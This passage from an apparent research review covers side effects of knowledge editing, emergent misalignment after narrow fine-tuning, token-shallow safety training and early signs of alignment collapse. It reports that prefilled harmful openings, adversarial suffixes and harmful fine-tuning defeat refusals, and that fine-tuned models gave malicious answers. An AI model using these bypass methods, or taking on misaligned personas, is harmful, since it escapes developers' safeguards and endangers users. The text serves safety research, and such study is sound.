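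The method also works on a sentence the original model has already written. Ravfogel and colleagues sample noise values that would have made the original model write exactly that sentence, then reuse them in the edited model. The result is a counterfactual in the strict sense, an estimate of what this sentence would have been with different weights. If the edit doesn't change the scores, the text stays the same. The result depends on the kind of noise assumed, because other kinds can match the same probabilities and produce different counterfactuals.

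Ravfogel and colleagues used the editing method MEMIT to make one copy of GPT-2 XL place the Louvre in Rome and another place koalas in New Zealand. They then gave the original and edited models the first five words of 500 random Wikipedia sentences and compared the continuations. The edited models' continuations differed from the original's by about 10 to 15 percent in edit distance, a measure of how much of one text must change to produce the other. Ideally the difference would be close to 0, since hardly any of the sentences were about museums or koalas. MEMIT still changed the continuations less than the other methods they tried, which included instruction tuning and steering activations.

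The figure shows that the edit changed unrelated text, but not that the text got worse. One different token changes the context for every later token, so a tiny shift in the scores can change the rest of a sentence. Some changes are improvements. After instruction tuning, for example, Llama 3 described an Egyptian athlete as a squash player instead of a weightlifter, which Ravfogel and colleagues count as correcting an error. In another sentence, the model replaced one false description of an academic with a different one.

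The edit was also incomplete, since many sentences about the Louvre would have kept the old location. Of 75 sentences in which the original model had placed the Louvre in Paris, only 54.6 percent changed to Rome. This figure probably understates how often the edited model would write "Rome" in a fresh text, because the reused noise comes from cases in which the original model chose Paris.

The sentences in which the location changed often changed in other ways too. In one, the original model wrote that Bernard le Gendre established the Louvre in Paris in 1308, while the edited model wrote that Pope Hadrian established it in Rome in 1108. Even an unedited model might mention a pope after writing "Rome". Forcing the original model to write "Rome" and then reusing the same sampling noise would show how much of the difference comes from that word.

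### Ripple effects

The *ripple effects* of an edited fact are the other facts that should change with it. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark for these effects, in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They illustrate its six kinds of test with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Test | Example | Correct result |
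|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Changes |
| Two steps, starting from the subject | What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | Changes |
| Two steps, ending at the subject | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Changes |
| Another name for the subject | Who are Prince Roger Nelson's siblings? | Changes |
| Other correct answers | Is Tyka Nelson still a sibling? | Stays |
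| Other relations | Who is Prince's mother? | Stays |

Cohen and colleagues kept only successful edits and test questions the model could answer before the edit. Even so, average accuracy across models was between 38 and 66 percent. The edits nearly always carried over to another name for the subject, but logical generalisation was much less reliable. With ROME, GPT-J passed 53.8 percent of the logical tests for random subjects and only 5.5 percent for popular ones.

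Models did better when Cohen and colleagues left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the average score was 29 points higher with this method than with ROME. The model could evidently work out many of the fact's consequences when the fact was in the prompt, so a lack of reasoning ability can't explain all the failures after editing.

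ROME's edit responds to the key for the subject's name, which may be one reason for these failures. A question about the founder of Paisley Park Records never mentions Prince, so it may not produce that key in the edited layer. Results in *SUIT* (2025) fit this explanation: on 100 edits about popular subjects, AlphaEdit passed every test that used another name for the subject but none of the two-step tests that ended at the subject. However, MEMIT passed only 13 percent of the tests with another name, while Cohen and colleagues had found pass rates of at least 86.8 percent for every method they tried, so scores on this benchmark depend a good deal on how researchers set it up.

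Cohen and colleagues looked at 200 failed answers after ROME edits in each of three models. The model gave the original answer in 20 to 27 percent of them. In the rest, it wrote something wrong or unrelated, or avoided answering with a phrase like "a mystery".

Research from 2026 measures missing consequences and side effects together. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, divide the facts near an edit into those that should change and those that should stay, and calculate

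share updated = implied facts with the correct new answer / all implied facts

share disturbed = facts that were right before and wrong after / all facts that should stay

Across five editing methods on GPT-J, the average edit updated 62.5 percent of the implied facts and disturbed 64.7 percent of the closely related facts that should have stayed the same, such as the subject's nationality. The second figure is a poor measure of damage to the rest of the model. AlphaEdit disturbed the most, at 71.2 percent, although its designers meant it to protect existing knowledge.

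Both errors can have the same cause. After a small training step on fact A with learning rate η,

change in loss on fact B ≈ −η (g_A · g_B)

where g_A and g_B are the gradients of the loss on the two facts. What happens to B depends on how well the gradients line up, and logic doesn't enter the formula. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) found that the similarity between two facts' gradients strongly indicated whether an edit to one would spread to the other. This held even for facts that were unrelated or contradicted each other.

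ROME and MEMIT compute their edits with a formula instead of many small training steps, but similar keys create the same problem. A question about Prince's mother and one about his siblings both produce a key for Prince. In Huang and colleagues' data, edits disturbed more of the facts that should have stayed the same when those facts' keys were close to each other or to the edited fact's key. Implied facts updated better when keys were moderately similar, but could update worse when keys were very similar and the facts needed different new answers. These are correlations, since the researchers didn't vary the keys themselves.

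### A thousand edits and the judgement of evidence

Tests of neighbouring facts can still miss damage to a more general ability. Many deployed models search documents before they answer, and must determine whether to rely on a document that contradicts their stored knowledge. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, tested how 1,000 edits affect this ability on unedited facts.

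Anand used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 174 facts whose subjects did not appear in any edit. Each question came with a passage that agreed with the model's remembered answer, gave a genuine update, made a plain false claim, or attributed a false claim to an unsupported authority. For the passages that disagreed with the model's memory, the measure was

margin = log P(passage's answer) − log P(remembered answer)

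The sign of the margin shows whether the model favours the passage or its memory, and the size shows how strongly. Anand sorted the decisions by margin size, from most to least confident, and averaged the error rate over increasing shares of questions answered. This average stays low if the model makes most of its mistakes at small margins. The measure matters in practice because a system can decline to answer when confidence is low.

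| Change to the model | MMLU | Perplexity | Spread of margins, compared with before | Rise in average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6275 | 9.80 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Random noise of matching size | 0.6250 | 9.90 | 0.98 | 0.005 |
| Careful LoRA | 0.6275 | 28.96 | 0.64 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 0.6050 | 11.49 | 0.62 | 0.102 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.2750 | 30.70 | 0.53 | 0.164 |

Careful LoRA fine-tuning left the MMLU score unchanged, but the margins varied much less, and the error rate on the quarter of decisions with the highest confidence rose from 21.7 to 34.2 percent. Both LoRA and MEMIT made the model worse at telling good evidence from bad, even though LoRA moved the typical margin towards memory and MEMIT moved it towards the passage, so the problem was not simply that the model had become too trusting.

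The unchanged MMLU score does not rule out a change of a few points in accuracy, because the sample was probably small. All the MMLU scores in the study are multiples of 0.0025, which suggests 400 questions. Perplexity nearly tripled, so LoRA clearly damaged the model's predictions of ordinary text.

Anand therefore added random noise at five strengths to see how much harm general damage would cause. The strongest noise raised perplexity to 25.97 and average error by 0.088, which is more than four fifths of the harm from LoRA. It also cut MMLU to 0.3725, so the noised model isn't a close match for the LoRA model, but the result leaves open how much of LoRA's effect is specific to editing. MEMIT gives clearer evidence of an effect specific to editing, because it raised average error by 0.102 while perplexity rose only to 11.49 and MMLU fell by about 2 points.

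It is also uncertain whether the content of the edits matters. Anand shuffled the answers among the edits. After 100 edits with a more aggressive form of LoRA, the shuffled edits reduced the spread of the margins as much as the real ones did. After 1,000 edits, this control was no longer useful because the shuffled edits destroyed the model.

To find where the MEMIT effect came from, Anand saved the changes to each of the five edited layers and added them back to the original model in different combinations. All five together reduced the spread of the margins to 0.62 of its original value. Any four reduced it to between 0.79 and 0.85, and any one alone left it between 0.97 and 1.03. The effect is therefore distributed across the layers and depends on how they work together, so testing them one at a time would have revealed almost none of it.

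The harm also showed up in a full retrieval system, where accuracy fell from 59.2 percent to 47.1 percent after LoRA and to 45.4 percent after MEMIT. The test was deliberately hard, with every search returning a correct document, an outdated one and a misleading one.

Results on the second model, Mistral-7B, support the direction of the effect but not its size. Careful LoRA raised average error by 0.090, 0.149 and 0.047 in three runs that differed only in the order of the edits. Even the smallest rise was more than ten times the largest rise from random noise. MEMIT reduced Mistral to chance on MMLU, so this run couldn't serve as a second test of the MEMIT result. AlphaEdit had also reduced Qwen to chance. In these collapsed models, every edit still counted as successful, and the standard check on neighbouring facts showed nothing unusual.

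### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning a model on one bad behavior can make it behave badly in other areas too. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this *emergent misalignment*. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the rate of such answers was 20 percent on eight selected questions but 6 percent on 48 questions chosen in advance. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course.

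*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from training GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. The misalignment also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, so a loss of refusal training can't fully explain it.

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to see what had changed inside the model, and looked for features that became more active after the bad training. They then added or subtracted the most promising ones one at a time. Adding any one of ten features made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. The strongest, which the researchers named the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Several others responded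 to sarcasm.

Wang and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a model to represent many kinds of character. Some of these characters are more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad medical advice, so when the model is fine-tuned on such advice, strengthening those characters lowers the training loss. The model then picks up their other habits too.

The toxic persona feature could also reveal a problem before it showed in the model's answers. The feature became noticeably more active when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still 0. Misaligned answers appeared once bad examples made up 25 percent of the health data or 75 percent of the code data. The feature perfectly separated the misaligned fine-tuned models in the study from the others, though the researchers had chosen it partly because its activity rose in those misaligned models.

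*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open models. Adding a single feature to an aligned model produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

### Evidence for a shared mechanism

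If fine-tuning strengthens characters that the model already represents, researchers should be able to find them before any bad training. Nadaf looked for them by having Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same responses twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Because the responses were identical, the difference in activations came from the description. Nadaf extracted the four main directions of this difference in each of four subject areas and found that the directions from different areas overlapped far more than they would by chance.

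Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to 0. But it also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the removal did not affect only the broad misalignment. Adding these directions to the original model, with no fine-tuning, raised misalignment to as much as 45.4 percent. Removing random directions during fine-tuning left broad misalignment at 27.5 percent.

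The timing of the removal also mattered. Taking the same directions out of a model that had already become misaligned eliminated only 36 percent of the misalignment. Nadaf also tried to prevent misalignment by stopping the weights from updating along these directions, but the rate was 26.6 percent, compared with 26.7 percent without the restriction. As with refusal, finding a direction in the activations that controls a behaviour doesn't show which weight changes produce that behaviour.

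In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for shared components in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. They ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the base model towards misalignment. Three heads were among the top five in all three models. The table shows the share of misaligned answers after they replaced the outputs of five heads with those from the base model.

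| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The outputs of the three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between models. However, the test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. All three datasets consisted of advice, so the heads may carry something specific to giving bad advice.

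Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared models trained on different formats. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but the average was −0.04 for those from medical advice and insecure code. In the model trained on medical advice, removing its own misalignment direction cut the misalignment rate from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3 percent. Apparently, no single misalignment direction works for every dataset.

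Li and colleagues also found that misalignment was stronger on prompts that resembled the training data. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each test prompt's activations were from the average of the training prompts. The correlation between this distance and how evil the fine-tuned model's answers were averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure is for groups of up to 20 prompts at the best layer, so prediction for single prompts would be weaker. In the advice datasets, prompts close to the training data also tended to be more open-ended, which may explain part of the pattern.

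Models instructed to act evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind, and Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to an evil persona. Their results are evidence against a complete switch that affects every prompt equally. They are weaker evidence against persona features, because fine-tuning could strengthen such a feature more on familiar kinds of prompt, whereas an instruction to act evil is present for every prompt.

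### Overtraining as an alternative

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) instead attribute misalignment to continued training after the model has learned the task. They fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were significantly more misaligned than their controls in both training runs, while three others were significantly more misaligned in only one run.

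The researchers then checked checkpoints saved during training. For each run with misalignment, the table shows the last checkpoint at which the difference from the control was not yet significant.

| Model and run | Last safe step, out of 40 | Task learned by then |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first run | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second run | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 99% |
| Qwen3-235B, first run | 24 | 97% |
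| Qwen3-235B, second run | 12 | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87% |

In five of the seven runs, stopping training early would have avoided significant misalignment while keeping at least 90 percent of the task performance. OpenAI doesn't give users access to intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so for that model the researchers lowered the learning rate to 3 percent of the default. This removed 76.5 percent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 percent of the task performance.

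Larger models were more affected, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and misalignment. But the correlation is based on 13 models, and much of it comes from the few largest. One of the 13 is GPT-4o, whose size is an outside estimate.

Training on insecure code consistently affected only 2 of 12 models, but when Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned. Misalignment appeared after 39 percent of the task on average, and stopping early enough to avoid it never kept 90 percent of the task performance. Some of this misalignment may not be overgeneralisation, because bad medical advice is close to the test's questions about harm and safety.

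The content of the training data must matter, not just the amount of training, because control models trained for the same number of steps on secure code did not become misaligned. A shared mechanism explains better than overtraining why training on a narrow task changes behavior elsewhere, though the amount of training helps explain when the effect becomes visible.

A toy model shows how the two fit together. Let a be a habit specific to writing insecure code, and let Z be a broader signal, such as a persona feature:

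insecure code = a + Z

broad misalignment = Z

Suppose both start at 0 and training pushes their sum up to 3. Gradient descent raises them equally, so each ends at 1.5. If misaligned answers appear only when Z is above 1, the model will look aligned until the sum reaches 2, when it has learned two thirds of the task. If training stops there, the model looks safe even though Z has already risen from 0 to 1.

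The evidence for this hidden change is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature rose before misaligned answers appeared, but they varied the share of bad data, not the length of training. Schreiber and Goldstein also tested models stopped early in training with adversarial prompts. DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as its secure-code control, but Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained model, as if the misalignment were already there.

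Reversing the damage is hard to interpret for the same reason. Wang and colleagues trained a model on insecure code, then almost eliminated its misalignment with just 35 steps of training on good health advice. That model was still more likely to write insecure code than one they had retrained on secure code, so they suggest that the health advice mainly suppressed the broader effect. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), models also seemed to recover after a few good examples, but largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Once the lengths matched, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly.

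## In what senses is alignment training shallow, and why?

A little further training can often undo safety training. Researchers tend to explain this by calling alignment shallow, but they use the word to make at least four different claims.

| Sense | Claim | How researchers test it |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | Training changes mainly the first few tokens of an answer | Compare token probabilities at each position |
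| Components | A few heads, neurons or directions carry the change | Patch or disable components |
| Layers | Only late layers change in ways that matter | Compare, restore or train selected layers |
| Cost of reversal | A little further training undoes the change | Retrain and count examples or steps |

Training can be shallow in one of these senses but not in another. DPO made GPT-2 less toxic through small shifts in thousands of neurons, and a different small change to the weights brought the toxicity back. That training was easy to reverse even though it did not depend on a few components. Sun and colleagues traced instruction following to a fairly small group of neurons, but the best candidates were in early layers. A change's position in the network also doesn't determine which part of the answer it affects, because the network runs all its layers for every token. For example, a change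 to one late neuron could affect every word of an answer, and changes throughout the network could affect only the first word.

### Measuring token depth

The claim about output tokens has the most direct measurements behind it. For a request x and an answer whose earlier tokens are y<k, the *per-token KL divergence* between the aligned and base models at position k is

KL(k) = Σ p_aligned(w | x, y<k) · log[p_aligned(w | x, y<k) / p_base(w | x, y<k)]

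summed over every possible next token w. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities, and it grows as the aligned model favours tokens that the base model finds unlikely.

Suppose answers have only two tokens. The first is "Sure" or "Sorry". After "Sure", the second token either gives harmful details or declines, and after "Sorry" it always declines. The table compares a base model with two trained versions and uses natural logarithms.

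| Model | P("Sure") | P(details after "Sure") | P(harmful answer) | KL, first token | KL, second token after "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | – | – |
| Token-shallow | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 | 2.22 | 0 |
| Token-deep | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 2.22 | 1.76 |

The two trained models look almost equally safe in ordinary use. But if something makes the answer begin with "Sure", the token-shallow model gives the details 90 percent of the time, like the base model, while the token-deep model gives them 10 percent of the time. Researchers can see this difference in the second-token divergence only if they supply the "Sure" themselves. Averaged over the answers that the token-deep model writes unaided, the second token adds only 0.01 × 1.76, or about 0.02, to the divergence.

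### The first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) measured this divergence in Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, using harmful answers to 330 requests. It was far higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

The researchers also tested how the opening words of an answer, by themselves, affect the rest of it. The base version of Llama gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the requests. When the researchers started its answers with a refusal phrase, that fell to between 2.1 and 16.4 percent, depending on the phrase. The model had already learned in pretraining how a refusal continues, so safety training only had to make it start one. The researchers also ran the opposite test on the chat model, which had refused every request. When its answer began with five tokens of a harmful reply, it produced harmful content in 42.1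 percent of cases, and with 40 tokens it did so in 57.0 percent.

These tests are better evidence than the divergence curve. Qi and colleagues cite work by Lin and others in which the gap between aligned and base models also shrank over the course of answers unrelated to safety. Later tokens depend heavily on the text before them, so two models may predict them similarly regardless of what safety training changed.

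Qi and colleagues attribute the shortcut to the training data. In supervised training, people rarely write examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. Reinforcement learning scores the model on its own answers, so once the model almost always opens with a refusal, harmful openings are too rare to bring much penalty, for the same reason that the second token added only 0.02 in the example above.

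Their remedy was to write the missing examples. For 256 harmful requests they paired a harmful answer h with a refusal r, and minimised

loss = 0.2 · E[−log π(r | x, h≤k)] + 0.8 · E[−log π(y′ | x′)]

The first term trains the model to refuse after the first k tokens of the harmful answer. Half the time k is 0, as in ordinary safety training, and otherwise it is from 1 to 100. The second term preserves the model's original answers y′ to harmless requests x′.

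After this training, the Llama chat model continued harmful openings of 5 to 40 tokens in only 2.8 to 4.5 percent of cases. The divergence at later tokens rose, as intended. Adversarial suffixes, strings optimised to get past a refusal, still worked on 18.4 percent of the requests, down from 36.5 percent. On ordinary instructions, the model's win rate against a reference model fell from 51.8 to 49.5 percent.

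The new model was still vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples, though often less so than the original. Alignment can therefore extend beyond the first few tokens of a response and still take little fine-tuning to reverse.

The opposite combination is possible too, at least under one condition. Fine-tuning the original chat model on harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 88.9 percent. Qi and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning with a loss that resists changes to the first five tokens. It multiplies each token's usual gradient by

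weight = 2σ(−β · rise in the token's log-probability)

with β set to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become about seven times as likely as it was, its gradient shrinks to 4 percent of normal at positions two to five, but only to 90 percent later in the answer. With this loss, harmful answers rose to just 4.6 percent. The condition is that whoever does the fine-tuning has to use the modified loss. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can insist on that, but nobody can impose it on people who have downloaded the weights.

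### Why early tokens carry the decision

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a more basic explanation. Language models learn to continue a text in keeping with what it already says, including text they wrote themselves. Lyu and colleagues call this *autoregressive consistency*. The formal definition requires that, for any ε > 0, there is a position in the training answer after which the base model gives each next token a probability above 1 − ε.

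Supervised training raises the score of the correct next token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the base model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.1 and each later token of the refusal 0.99, the push is 0.9 at the first token and 0.01 at each later one. Training therefore mostly changes whether the model starts a refusal and has almost no effect on how it continues one. DPO also lowers the probability of a harmful answer, but the same factor applies, so it barely changes the later tokens of that answer, which are predictable from the earlier ones.

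Lyu and colleagues prove that this imbalance can last. If one training step hardly changes the late tokens, they stay predictable, and the next step hardly changes them either. But the theorem requires smaller steps when there are more of them, which limits the total change in the weights, so it doesn't show that late tokens would stay the same however long training went on.

The data support only a softer version of the assumption, as Lyu and colleagues acknowledge. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply over the first few positions and then levelled off. They argue that even 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where many wordings would do. That is fair, but at 0.5 training's push on the token is still half its maximum. The account is therefore better at explaining why training favours early tokens than why late ones would hardly change.

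*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives a different reason, arguing that the training signal weakens with position because later tokens depend on longer stretches of text and influence fewer predictions after them. The paper reports a divergence in Llama 3.1 8B of about 1.8 early in the answer and 0.5 late in it. But position can't be the whole explanation, because Qi and colleagues used only 256 harmful requests to teach a model to refuse up to 100 tokens into an answer. Autoregressive consistency predicts this result, since a refusal is very unlikely after a harmful opening and so produces a strong training signal wherever it comes.

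Bach and colleagues count the tokens to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the aligned model does, and treat them as a sign of unfinished learning. The count is hard to interpret because each model's probabilities sum to 1, so such tokens exist wherever the two models differ. In harmful contexts there were also more of them at the start of the answer (45) than later (35), although training had changed the model most at the start.

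Token depth also depends on the training recipe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with staged preference training. The staged version suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO at positions 20 to 100.

Making alignment deeper may still not be enough. Lyu and colleagues trained a Llama model in a similar way to Qi and colleagues, then tested it by inserting harmful passages of 25 to 100 tokens into its answers. The model continued harmfully in 4 to 21 percent of cases when the passage opened the answer, and in 18 to 34 percent when it interrupted a refusal already under way. Training the model to recover from interruptions anywhere in the answer cut the rate for interrupted refusals to between 3 and 6 percent, but left the rate for opening passages about the same.

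### Harm signals late in an answer

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that when a model continues a harmful answer, its activations still encode the harm, even though the model doesn't refuse. In chat models, a fixed marker shows where the assistant's turn begins. The researchers inserted this marker into partly written answers and trained linear probes on the activations there. The probes told harmful answers from harmless ones with more than 99.5 percent accuracy, and the two kinds became easier to separate as the answer went on. Probes on the answer's last token did noticeably worse.

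They then supplied Gemma 2 9B with the first 500 tokens of harmful answers. The unmodified model refused to continue in at most 1.3 percent of cases on any of four test sets. A version trained with Qi and colleagues' method refused in 47 to 61 percent, which makes sense because that training had covered only the first 100 tokens. A probe at the marker detected nearly all of the harmful answers. Across the open models in the study, it still did so at 2,500 tokens.

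A separate text classifier can also recognise a long harmful passage, so the probes alone don't show that the model can use the information. A second experiment, in which the researchers inserted the marker and let the model continue, is more convincing. Claude Sonnet 4 had refused less than 25 percent of the time after 100 harmful tokens, but with the marker it refused more than 95 percent of the time, even after 500. This fits the idea that training ties refusal to the start of an answer, because the marker puts the next token at the start of an answer again. The refusal mechanism was intact, but continuing the answer normally did not trigger it.

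*SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes use of the model's early decision to comply or refuse instead of trying to spread that decision over more of the reply. The model first writes an assessment of what the user wants, then a label such as "comply" or "refuse", and then the reply. In one version, reinforcement learning rewards the model when its label suits the conversation. When Llama-3.1-8B was tested on conversations that lead up to a harmful request over several turns, the average share of safe replies rose from 59.9 percent to 66.3 percent with the new prompt alone and to 90.4 percent after training.

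The trained model diverged from the same prompted model before training across the whole assessment, with the difference peaking near the label and then fading. Both versions differed from the plain model without the prompt from the first token onwards. A claim about token depth therefore needs to specify the comparison model. Here, the first comparison isolates the effect of training, while the second includes the effect of the new format.

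The safety of the reply still depends on a short stretch of text. Overwriting the label made replies safer or less safe depending on the new label, and leaving the label out of the design did more damage than any other change Ma and colleagues tried. The method also raised refusals from 10.0 to 20.4 percent on a set of harmless requests that sound risky.

### Components and layers

Whether alignment is shallow, in the sense of involving few parts of the model, depends on whether one counts directions or components. In some chat models, a single direction carries the refusal signal, but many components help compute it.

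The claim about late layers is weaker. Several studies find the largest changes there, but large changes are not necessarily important. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025) reports that weight changes grew towards the upper layers, but changes in the middle layers correlated best with improved performance. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that the final layers were the most sensitive to training and the middle ones were stable. Yet training only a middle block of layers beat standard LoRA by up to 10.2 percent on grade-school mathematics.

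*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared the size of internal changes with their causal importance in four models fine-tuned for sentiment classification, translation and question answering. The components that mattered most for a task clustered in certain layers, but these were largely unrelated to the layers that had changed most. One reason may be that a change in an early layer also alters the inputs to every later layer, so differences can grow from layer to layer.

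Those three studies concern ordinary fine-tuning, but work on preferences and alignment gives similar results. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) reports substantial gains from preference training of only the bottom layers of Llama-3.1-8B, but limited gains from training only the top layers. *MENTIS* (2026) finds the largest change from alignment at layer 20 in Llama-3.1-8B and around layer 14 in Mistral-7B. Neither peak is at the end, since both models have 32 layers. The study does not show that the peak layer is necessary for the aligned behaviour. Safety training can also change early layers.

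### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In 2023, Zhou and others proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which says that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training" and that alignment teaches it only which style of response to use. Their main evidence was that training on 1,000 examples could make a pretrained model good at following instructions.

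Later supporters pointed instead to how few weights need to change, or to prompts that do the job with no training at all. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put these arguments on one scale:

C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given the weights θ

In this version, the hypothesis is that many hard tasks need only a short program once the pretrained model is available. The program can contain training examples, a LoRA update or a prompt, in compressed form. The three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6 and 29.6 percent on grade-school mathematics. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the largest model's score to 72.2 percent. The reported lengths are upper bounds, because nobody can compute the shortest program, and they don't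 include the work of finding the program.

The strong form of the hypothesis, that alignment teaches only style, does not hold up well. Vergara-Browne and colleagues discuss studies by Raghavendra and others and by Lambert, in which performance on many tasks kept improving well beyond the first handful of examples. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) uses a narrow definition of "superficial" that allows changes only to the final step, which turns activations into token scores. Such changes were enough for safety and for avoiding toxic language, but they left a gap in mathematics and truthfulness. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that a model may already have knowledge that isn't linearly readable at the last layer. The safety result shows that a very late change can be enough, but not that ordinary safety training works that way.

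A behaviour that a short program can add may still be hard to remove. One line of code can set every weight in a model to zero, but undoing that without a copy of the weights would require training the model again. Researchers therefore need to measure the difficulty of reversal separately, by retraining the model or perhaps by forecasting it from the curvature of the loss.

In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn against extending findings about particular components, layers or interventions beyond the checkpoints tested. They add that the early-token results do not show that all aligned models share a single shallow structure, or explain every jailbreak. The weakness to harmful openings is well documented across model families, from Llama and Qwen to Claude Sonnet 4. But the divergence curves behind the claim about output tokens come from a few Llama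 and Gemma models, and outsiders cannot measure them for a closed model like Claude.

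## Can internal measurements predict when alignment training will fail?

Companies that let customers fine-tune their models, and anyone who builds on downloaded weights, would like to know in advance which fine-tuning will undo the safety training. Several papers from 2026 look for a warning sign in the model's weights, gradients or activations.

A measurement predicts failure only if researchers take it before they see the outcome and it works on models and data they did not use to design it. It should also predict failure better than simpler methods, such as checking the training data for harmful content, noting the learning rate and number of steps, or measuring how far the weights moved overall. Once the fine-tuned model exists, researchers can also test it with a few hundred harmful requests. An explanation, by contrast, should identify what caused the failure, even if nobody could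 have measured the cause in time.

### Sharp directions in the weights

Some changes to a model's weights affect its answers far more than others of the same size. The *Fisher information matrix* describes these differences. For prompts x and answers y that the model itself would give, it is

F = E[s sᵀ], where s is the gradient of log π(y|x) with respect to the weights

A small change Δ in the weights then changes the model's probabilities by

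KL divergence ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

Suppose a model has two weights and F has 100 and 0.01 on its diagonal, with zeros elsewhere. Moving the first weight by 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.5, while moving the second by 0.1 gives 0.00005. Researchers call the first direction *sharp* and the second *flat*. In a larger matrix the sharp directions are the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and they usually combine many weights.

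If the prompts are harmful requests and the answers are refusals, the sharp directions are those where a small change to the weights disturbs refusal most. The full matrix has one row for every weight in the model, so researchers estimate it separately for each weight matrix, using about a hundred examples.

### The theory of fourth-power growth

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, start from a puzzle. If only a few directions matter for safety, harmless fine-tuning should almost always miss them. They prove that a random change of length η to a model with n weights causes an expected alignment loss of about

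η² × (sum of the eigenvalues of F) / 2n

which is tiny when n is in the billions. Alignment loss here means the drop in the average log-probability of the answers the developers want. Yet harmless fine-tuning often does damage safety.

Their explanation is that fine-tuning can start out in a safe direction and then turn. The theory applies to models that meet three conditions:

- **Low-rank sensitivity:** nearly all the sharpness lies in a few directions.
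- **Initial orthogonality:** at the start, the fine-tuning gradient has almost no component in those directions.
- **Curvature coupling:** as the weights move, the gradient turns towards the sharp directions at a rate of at least γ.

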